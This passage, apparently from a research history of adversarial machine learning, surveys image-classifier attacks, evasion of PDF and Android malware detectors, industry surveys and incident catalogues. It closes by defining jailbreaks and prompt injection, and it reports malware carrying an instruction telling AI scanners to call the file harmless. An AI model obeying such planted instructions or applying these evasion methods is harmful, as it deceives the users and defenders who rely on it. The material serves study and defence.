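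The wider definition did not displace the narrow one. The MIT group's 2019 paper again describes adversarial examples as natural inputs with imperceptible changes.

### Which attackers need a small change?

In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which challenged the usual reason for studying small changes. Papers on defences often described imperceptible changes as a serious security threat. The "standard rules" in these papers gave the attacker an image chosen at random from the data and allowed only a small change to it, usually within a fixed norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to obey these rules and couldn't find one.

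They classified attackers by how much freedom they have:

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, changed too little for a person to notice | No real case found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Getting an embarrassing picture of a particular person past a website's filter |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that doesn't arouse suspicion | Passing a face-recognition checkpoint where the guard doesn't compare faces |
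| Content-constrained | Anything with the required content or function | Uploading any banned image at all, or sending malware that still works |
| Unconstrained | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A person uploading an embarrassing picture of someone has to start from that picture, but can add a border or scribble on the background as long as the victim remains recognisable. An internet troll who wants to get any banned image onto a site can try one image after another.

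Gilmer and colleagues then examined the attacks that papers on defences had used as motivation. One was a stop sign altered so subtly that a driverless car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another was a pair of patterned glasses that makes a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. If a guard is also watching, a good prosthetic disguise would work better because it fools the guard too. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could subtly alter the number plate, but a human may then review the misread plate. A spray that overexposes the photograph defeats the reviewer as well. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount would gain little, because a bank clerk who compares the image with the payment will reverse the transaction.

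### The attack that changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues proposed the test set attack as a simple check on any set of rules. The attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they increased the error rate on unaltered data. The MIT group's defended CIFAR-10 network, for example, misclassified 12.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 4.8% for the same design with normal training. An attacker submitting random photographs would need about 8 attempts on average against the defended network and 21 against the undefended one.

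People were already doing something like this for fun. "Not Hotdog" was a phone app for detecting hot dogs in pictures. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter and found users who had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably knew nothing about the model's design or training data.

They also tested the MIT group's MNIST network, which nobody had broken with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They defined the background of a digit as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one, and let an attacker change the background freely. The digit stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was six. The background changes were so large that a norm limit wide enough to include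 them would also include pictures of other digits. A better defence under the standard rules would therefore be unlikely to stop this attack.

The MIT group had never claimed robustness to such changes, so the test doesn't refute its result. But the test does show that the result has little bearing on whether someone can get a recognisable picture past a filter. The group was less careful in the paper's abstract, where it promised a "concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary".

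Gilmer and colleagues then argued that a change that makes ordinary errors more common should be presumed to make the system less secure. In an earlier study of an artificial high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and others had found that an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model misclassified fewer than one in 100 million random test points. In such a space, a region containing a tiny share of the points can still lie close to most of them. The networks in that study were already almost as robust as their error rates allowed, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer errors. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown such a tight relationship between error rate and robustness for real images.

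### Goodfellow's dissent and the toy game

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument and wrote a separate subsection under his own name. He held that the share of possible inputs a model gets wrong usually doesn't matter for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. For example, the images produced by the fast gradient sign method make up a vanishingly small part of all possible images, yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them.

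He also thought that researchers should judge a loss of ordinary accuracy by how often they expect attacks. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a and raises it on attacked inputs by b. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worthwhile only when the share of attacked inputs is greater than

a / (a + b).

For a defence called adversarial logit pairing, tested on ImageNet, this break-even share was 7.1%, so the gain under attack was about 13 times the loss on ordinary images. Goodfellow warned that such estimates depend on the attack used in the test, because a better attack would reduce the gain. That same July, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye found an attack that cut the defence's accuracy to 0.6%, leaving almost no gain to offset the loss.

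Goodfellow and his co-authors largely agreed about the realism of small changes. In his 2018 lecture he called the standard rules a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a current security problem. He compared them to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The game has clear rules but has proved very hard for the defender to win. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended it in 2014 as an easily measured problem, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones.

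By 2018, the best defences trained the network directly on the measure later used to test it, and the resistance this produced didn't seem to extend to other kinds of change. Small changes to inputs therefore didn't seem as useful a model as fruit flies are in genetics, where much of what researchers learn from the flies is true of other animals. Goodfellow could still reply that basic research often takes longer than four years to pay off. In a footnote to the joint paper, he defended studying small changes as a way to learn about deep networks, which might later help security.

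Gilmer and colleagues recommended that security papers start from a real system and a real attack. As an example, they cited Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling suspicious words and built a filter to cope with it. They suggested testing models on some harmless kinds of alteration that had been kept out of training. They expected this to be more reliable than searching for the worst small change, because that search is computationally intractable in general, and at least 18 defences had already passed such a test and then failed a better one. A defender may also be able to protect a system without changing the classifier. A voice assistant, for example, can notify its owner whenever it receives a command. Research on small changes could continue, but they wanted researchers to present it as a contribution to machine learning.

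Biggio and Roli, who worked in security, had reached a similar view of small changes, but they still assumed that an attacker starts from a particular input and can change it only by a limited amount. Gilmer and colleagues questioned that assumption too, since a troll or a malware author can create a new input from scratch.

### Patterns that predict but are easy to change

While others argued about attackers, the MIT group asked why adversarial examples exist. Some earlier explanations treated them as flaws in the model, caused by overfitting or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of them come from patterns in the data that do help predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

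They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, the feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

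Suppose a measure of ear shape is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture in the fur is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Either measure alone separates the animals perfectly. If an attacker can shift either measure by 0.1, ear shape still gives the right answer but texture gives the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so nothing in it favors ear shape over texture.

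To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled photographs.
2. Choose a new label for each photograph.
3. Change the photograph very slightly so that the network gives it the new label.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

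The new labels were random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other. For example, the rule might label every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". To a person, the labels in the second training set are wrong. A network that learned from the visible animals would call an ordinary deer a dog.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
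| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time, so the second network had learned something about real deer from slightly altered pictures of cats. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of deer.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training image. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. This kept the patterns that the robust network used and made the others uninformative. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy both on normal photographs and under attack. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead,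 the network trained on them was accurate on normal photographs but had almost no resistance to attack.

They also analyzed a simple case mathematically, in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution. The most accurate classifier then weights each independent feature by its average divided by its variance. Suppose one feature averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a variance of 1, and another averages 0.1 or −0.1 with a variance of 0.0025. The weights are 1 and 40. A typical example scores 1 + 4 = 5, and an attacker who shifts the second feature by 0.2 lowers the score by 8, to −3. Adversarial training works roughly as if both features were noisier than they are. Adding 0.05 to each variance changes the weights to about 0.95 and 1.9, and the same attack fails. But the classifier now gives less weight to its more reliable feature, which is one reason robust networks can be less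 accurate on ordinary data.

The theory also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with rule-based labels. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

### Replies to the MIT group

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises six comments on the paper that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but both successfully repeated the altered-label experiment, and no attempt at replication failed.

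Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations had also added faint traces of robust patterns. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. When trained on the set with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, well above chance, so robust patterns explain some of the 63.3% result. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result rather than the CIFAR-10 one.) When trained on the set with rule-based labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% from the rule-based set is therefore better evidence for the theory than the higher 63.3% from the random set.

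Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He changed each image to fool one network while keeping ten others, trained from different starting weights, on the right answer. With L-infinity changes, the usual attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time and his attack only 0.8%, though both fooled the original network almost every time. He then trained networks on the altered images, shifting every label by one class:

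| Attack used to alter the training images | Correct label on normal photographs | Shifted label on normal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual attack, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network that gives the shifted label has learned from the visible object in the picture. Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples gave that label most of the time and learned nothing useful from the alterations. Even with the usual attack, the L-infinity network relied more on the visible object than on the alteration. This weakens the MIT group's suggestion that networks prefer fragile patterns, at least as a general rule.

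Nakkiran also made an artificial problem in which fragile patterns played no part. The images were nearly all black or nearly all white, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart even if every pixel changes by 0.9. But a deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. To fit a mislabelled white square among correctly labelled ones, the network has to change its answer over a short distance. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

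The MIT group replied that they had never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are bugs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they restated their claim more modestly, saying that fragile but useful patterns cause at least some of the vulnerability, so removing bugs such as overfitting won't eliminate it. They added that Nakkiran's examples lacked useful patterns and didn't transfer, which fitted their account of transfer. This modest claim about the cause of the vulnerability is well supported, but neither side measured what share of adversarial examples comes from each cause.

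Another commentator, Eric Wallace, got similar results without adversarial examples, by training networks on another network's ordinary mistakes. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw the theory as a special case of models' familiar tendency to rely on superficial correlations that fail when the data change. They wanted researchers to study robustness more broadly, as Gilmer had urged the year before.

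The MIT group called adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide that a texture shouldn't count. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction and considers why people miss them. We may lack the visual acuity to see them, or be unable to take in fine patterns spread over a whole image. But it describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw, so the patterns in some of these images may not be entirely foreign to us. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to networks packing more features into a layer than it has units.

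This research was not originally about attackers, but it soon led to an attack. Nakkiran pointed out that the MIT experiment could be adapted for data poisoning. Someone who can make imperceptible changes to every training image, while leaving all the labels correct, can cause the trained network to classify cats as birds and dogs as deer 43.7% of the time.

### Was there a schism?

A schism is a split in a group that was once united. The spam researchers and the deep learning researchers started separately and later began to work together, so the word gets the order of events wrong. It also suggests that computer security was on one side and machine learning on the other, which doesn't fit where the main papers appeared:

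| | Spam, malware and general attacks on learning, 2004–2013 | Deep networks, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning or data mining venue | Dalvi and colleagues (2004), Lowd and Meek (2005), Globerson and Roweis (2006), Xu and colleagues (2009), Brückner and Scheffer (2011), Biggio and colleagues (2012 and 2013) | Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues |
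| Computer security venue | Barreno and colleagues (2006), Nelson and colleagues (2008), Huang and colleagues (2011), Šrndić and Laskov (2013) | Papernot's distillation and substitute-model papers, Carlini and Wagner's attacks on distillation and on ten detectors |

Seven of the eleven earlier papers appeared at machine learning or data mining venues, and four of the eight on deep networks appeared at security venues. A different selection of papers would change the numbers, but both groups clearly include work from both fields. Deep learning researchers who overlooked the earlier work often overlooked papers from conferences in their own field.

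The researchers were divided more by the problem they were trying to solve than by their training. Someone protecting a spam filter starts with what an opponent wants and is able to do, while someone studying an image network starts with a surprising mistake and asks what it shows about how networks learn. Papernot and Carlini, both trained in security, spent much of their time on small changes to images, while Gilmer, a machine learning researcher at Google, made one of the most detailed cases for starting with real attackers. Goodfellow argued for both approaches.

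They also built their tools together. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) has 26 authors from 17 institutions, including Pennsylvania State University, Berkeley, Google Brain and the security company Symantec.

Machine learning conferences later honoured papers from both traditions. In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave its Test of Time award to the 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on poisoning support vector machines. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations gave its first Test of Time awards, and the 2013 paper by Szegedy's group was the runner-up.

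## Malware detectors and attacks on deployed systems, 2014 to 2026

While deep learning researchers tested defences on photographs, security researchers continued to attack malware detectors. They began attacking deployed systems built by others, and later asked companies what attacks they had seen. The results can be used to check how closely the attackers described in research papers resemble real ones.

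### Attacking PDFrate from outside

PDFrate, an online service at George Mason University, scored PDF files by how malicious they looked. It used a random forest, which counts the votes of many decision trees, and 202 features, such as how often certain keywords occurred. In 2014 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who had built the structural PDF detector the year before, tried to get malicious files past PDFrate.

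*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) credits Šrndić and Laskov with dividing what an attacker may know about a classifier into its training data, its features and its learning algorithm. In their PDFrate study, the attacker always knew many of the features, because the designers had published them, but did not always know the training data or the algorithm. An attacker without the training data collected similar files, and one without the algorithm trained an SVM as a surrogate.

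Šrndić and Laskov left the malicious code unchanged and inserted extra text into a part of the file that PDF viewers skip. PDFrate searched the file for keywords without interpreting it as a viewer would, so it counted this text too. Spammers had exploited a similar difference by hiding words that filters read but recipients didn't see. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and detection rate. Its designers had suggested training it on files altered as they expected an attacker to alter them, but this helped only if the attacker did exactly what they expected.

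### Evolved PDF files

In 2016 Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans, at the University of Virginia, showed that an attacker needed neither a gradient nor a list of features. Their program worked by artificial evolution:

1. Take a malicious PDF that the detector catches and make many variants of it, by randomly deleting parts or inserting parts of harmless files.
2. Open each variant on an isolated test computer and reject those that no longer carry out the attack.
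3. Submit the rest to the detector, keep the variants with the least suspicious scores, and repeat.

They tried this on 500 malicious files and two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost (the later name of Šrndić and Laskov's structural detector). For every file, the program found a working variant that got past PDFrate and another that got past Hidost. The best attack by Hidost's designers had worked for only one file in 4,000. About three-quarters of the variants evolved against Hidost also got past PDFrate, but hardly any of those evolved against PDFrate got past Hidost.

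The attack took days of computing on an ordinary machine. It also needed a numerical score for every variant, whereas a detector that only blocks or delivers a file gives an attacker much less information.

### Image methods on Android malware

The same year, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted an image attack to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, each described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. A feature might record whether the app asks to use the camera or whether its code contains a certain web address. They knew of no public malware detector that used a neural network on such features, so they trained their own. Their standard design was about 98% accurate.

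An image attack can change every pixel slightly, but an app either has a feature or lacks it. The attack therefore computed the gradient, added the one missing feature that would do most to make the app look harmless, and then repeated the process. It never removed features, and it added only those that an app declares in its manifest, a file that lists its permissions and components, because an extra line there shouldn't interfere with the code. It added at most 20 features to each app, while the average malicious app already had 62.

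The attack made the networks miss about 35% to 84% of the malware they had previously caught, depending on the network. One version of the standard design missed 63%, with an average of 14.5 added features.

Grosse and colleagues then tried to protect the networks by giving them fewer features, but this usually made them more vulnerable. When they kept only the manifest features, the share of malware that got through rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, because the attacker could now add any kind of feature the network used. Distillation helped a little, and retraining on adversarial examples helped most of the networks.

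### Feature space and problem space

The attack on the Android networks produced lists of features, but a criminal has to distribute an app. Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real objects, such as apps or PDF files, the problem space. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues write the conversion of an object z into its feature list x as x = φ(z). For software, this conversion usually can't be reversed, because several apps may share one list and some lists belong to no app.

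DREBIN, for example, records separately which permissions an app requests and which its code uses. Suppose a malicious app secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and the gradient shows that its request for permission to send messages is the feature that counts most toward classifying it as malware. Switching that feature off gives a feature list in which the app uses a permission it never requested. Someone could build such an app and get it past the detector, but it wouldn't work, because Android would block its messages.

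Adding features is safer but has side effects. Suppose a detector blocks any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 2. Adding code that uses a certain map service would lower the score by 3, but that code also needs permission to read the phone's location, which raises the score by 1.5, and contacts a server, which raises it by 1. The app would then score 1.5 and still be blocked. Adding a second piece of harmless code, which lowers the score by 2.5 and has side effects that raise it by 0.5, would bring the score to −0.5, and the detector would let the app through.

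If T is the whole series of changes to the app, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. An attack in the problem space can exist only if some permitted list of features fools the classifier. That is not enough, because the attacker also needs real changes to the app that still fool the classifier once the side effects are included.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four conditions:

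| Condition | What the attacker must specify |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes a program can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it |
| Preserved semantics | What the altered object must still do, and which tests will check this |
| Plausibility | What would convince a person who inspects the object that it is genuine |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the changes must survive, such as the removal of unused code |

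The second condition has to be checked with tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. The 2016 attack on Android malware does well on this condition but badly on the fourth, because a defender can look for permissions that an app requests but never uses.

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet all four conditions. It copies pieces of working code from harmless apps into a malicious one. Using 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they got malware past DREBIN's detector, a linear SVM, and past a version hardened against evasion. Producing each evasive app took a few minutes on average. They consider a cap on the number of altered features, such as the 20 additions above, less relevant to such attacks because the app only has to work and look normal.

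They also noted that of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning published in the previous six years, only about 40 concerned malware, and many of those were confined to the feature space.

### Cylance and Tesla

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber, announced that they had found a way to evade the antivirus product of Cylance, a company that advertised its use of machine learning. They had examined the software on their own computers and discovered that it made exceptions for certain well-known programs, including a video game. When they appended text from the game to malicious files, the product accepted all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance acknowledged the weakness and changed the product.

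This was a good-word attack, fourteen years after Lowd and Meek's. The product ran on its customers' machines, so Ashkenazy and Zini had nearly white-box access, but they used it to read the code and computed no gradients. They exploited an exception that engineers had made for trusted software, which training the model against small perturbations would not have removed.

A few months earlier, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, had tested the automatic steering on a Tesla Model S. The researchers put three small stickers on the road surface at a junction, and the system detected them as a lane marking and steered the car towards the oncoming lane. The stickers were visible to anyone, and the attack did not depend on hiding them. Preventing the system from detecting a real lane marking was harder and required conspicuous alterations. Tesla replied that the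 attack was not a real-world concern because a driver can take over at any time. The test shows that the steering system could make a dangerous mistake, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried to cause one.

### What companies report

Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) was the first substantial survey of companies. It drew on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them cybersecurity companies. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, said it "looks futuristic".

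Siva Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none made cars or drones. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.) The researchers thought the fear of poisoning might come from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 after users taught it to post offensive messages.

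Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Biggio was one of the researchers. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning:

- Job seekers had gamed a recruitment system.
- Two people mentioned image-recognition errors in driverless cars, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
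- Someone reported, without details, that systems had been retrained to give false outputs.
- A partner company's employees, afraid that automation would replace them, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

The other nineteen answers described data breaches or ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, or were too vague to classify. That leaves one clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 people. Their systems may have suffered other attacks that nobody noticed.

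*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, compared the access attackers have in research papers with the access companies give outsiders. It collected answers from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases, and for a black-box attack in 34.6%. These figures do not show whether an attack would succeed.

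Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and set the answers beside the needs of eleven published black-box attacks:

| Queries allowed or needed | Share of practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | |
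| No limit | 15.6% | |

The remaining practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often "too generous with the attacker" and concentrate on numbers of queries that companies rarely allow. The first conclusion follows from the figures on white-box access. The second is weaker than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 50,000 or sets no limit. In the last three rows combined, 24.1% of practitioners allow more than 1,000 queries.

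Their figures on poisoning show a similar mismatch. In most of the poisoning papers they considered, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but few practitioners took that share of their data from public sources. They usually took either a large part or none.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. It found no such link for a background in machine learning. This fits the idea that training shapes what people worry about, but the sample is far too small to establish it. For work experience, the p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance if none existed, was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. Only the first is below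 the customary limit of 0.05, but the difference between the two means almost nothing. The academic half of the study tested a teaching exercise on students at Carnegie Mellon University, so the study does not compare companies' opinions with those of researchers.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In July 2022 Kathrin Grosse presented survey results at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. Most practitioners, when asked about defences against adversarial attacks, had replied, in effect, "Why do so?" According to slides that Giovanni Apruzzese and his colleagues later showed at the first SaTML conference, people from industry at the seminar repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese's group, which included employees of Meta and the antivirus company Norton, set out to check this.

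They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system looks for phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. In July 2022 the system could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The group studied 100 evasive pages, and screenshots of them are on the project's website. The makers of these pages had used old tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

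The phishing study is good evidence that simple tricks work against a modern detector. It is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because it covered only pages the detector was unsure about. A successful maximum-confidence attack makes the detector sure that a page is harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. The slides give "We cannot prove it (yet)" as the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

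Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook filters spam. A post passes through several layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop people who send very many requests, as the evolved PDF attack would have to, and few posts reach the deep learning models at the end. A spammer may not learn the outcome for some time, or know which layer was responsible.

A phishing contest in 2021 showed that counting queries can be a poor way to measure the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to get pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Yet of the research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave the cost of an attack in dollars,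 and none counted human labour.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reviewed all 1,549 papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% concerned images. By then, most adversarial machine learning papers at these conferences used the data and models that deep learning researchers had made popular, not spam or malware.

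Criminals may also not need to fool the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, compares machine learning with cryptography, where breaking into a computer is usually much easier than breaking the mathematics that runs on it. A thief who wants a company's model can try to copy it by sending it thousands of carefully chosen queries, but will probably find it easier to hack the server that stores it.

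### The case for studying the worst case

Many researchers reply that they aim to find weaknesses before criminals do. Apruzzese and colleagues accept part of this argument, because nobody can rule out that powerful attackers will adopt these methods later.

A test on Gmail's malware scanning supports the reply. Gmail uses a model to identify the type of each attached file and send it to a suitable scanner. Google had published the model, so anyone could compute its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025, reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file misled the model in 90% of cases, and that Google then deployed a hardened version. The paper notes that a real attacker might try random changes instead of computing gradients, but assumes that the attacker would otherwise search in the same way. On that assumption, computing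 gradients lets a defender quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker could find by trial and error, as happened with the evolved PDF files.

The reply defends the assumptions about the attacker's knowledge better than the limits on the attacker's changes. Assuming too much knowledge only makes a test stricter, but a network trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel has no particular resistance to a block of text at the end of a file or three stickers on a road. Much of the research on images gave attackers more knowledge than most real ones have and less freedom to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues criticised the limits on changes in 2018, and the Cylance and Tesla cases support their criticism.

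Looking for the worst case also takes less work than defending against it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks aren't worth their drawbacks for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the gradients of such a detector or freely query it, and its features depend on one another, so few changes to them correspond to real network traffic. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the most demanding part of an attack is the engineering needed to produce many varied samples with nothing obvious in common, not the optimisation. This explains why criminals have had little use for gradients so far, but it also means that anyone who had already done the engineering could add them with little extra work.

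### Incident records

Siva Kumar and colleagues called in 2020 for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps for ordinary hacking. MITRE and Microsoft launched one later that year, now called ATLAS. It distinguishes real incidents from exercises by researchers, and classifies the Cylance bypass as an exercise.

Two of its real incidents involve face recognition. In China, two people used photographs of faces and phones with tampered cameras to get into a local government's tax system, and collected $77 million with false invoices. In California, a man made false unemployment claims in other people's names and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained driving licences that combined their details with photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig when he photographed his face for the identity-checking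 system. Neither crime required knowledge of how the model worked, and in the Californian case the model correctly matched two pictures of the same man.

The newer reports concern language models. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI tool examining the file to declare it harmless. The instruction failed in the company's tests. In November 2025 Google reported an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Both reports are first-hand accounts of real files, though from companies that sell security products. They show that some malware authors now try to deceive AI tools or use them to evade detection, but the files were prototypes and neither company reported any victims.

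In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still reported no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this and added no new search. Incident records are also a poor source of such evidence. A company that finds an evasive file can see what was added to it, but usually can't tell whether the attacker chose the additions with a gradient, by trial and error or by luck. If the attack went unnoticed, the company has no file to examine.

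## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a process often called alignment. By 2022 people were finding text that defeated this training or made a model act against its user's interests. Several researchers who had broken defences for image classifiers, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, moved on to language models.

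Researchers studying attacks on language models no longer treated the security and deep learning histories of adversarial examples as separate. In 2023 the two best-known papers on attacks against aligned models both cited Biggio's PDF attack alongside Szegedy's paper. From the work on images, researchers kept automated search, surrogate models and the habit of measuring the worst case. From computer security, they kept the assumption that an attacker has something to gain and studies a defence before attacking it. They mostly dropped the limit on how much an attacker could change the input.

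### Two kinds of attacker

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to build a bomb. In prompt injection, a third party takes over a model that is working for an honest user, through text in something the user has asked the model to read, such as an email, a web page or a file. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that jailbreaks usually threaten the public, while prompt injection harms particular users, for example by stealing their data or deleting their files.

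| | Spam evasion | Image attack | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The sender | Usually a researcher | The user | Someone whose text the model reads |
| Limit on the input | The advertisement must still sell | The change must be small | Almost none | The text must reach the model, and sometimes escape the user's notice |
| Success | The filter delivers the message | The model gives a wrong label | The model produces forbidden content | The model does something its user didn't ask for |

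Prompt injection is closer to spam than to the attacks on image classifiers, because an outsider sends material to someone else's system and benefits if the system mishandles it. Jailbreaks have no good parallel in the spam research, because the person using the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, whereas the owner of the mailbox wanted the filter to work.

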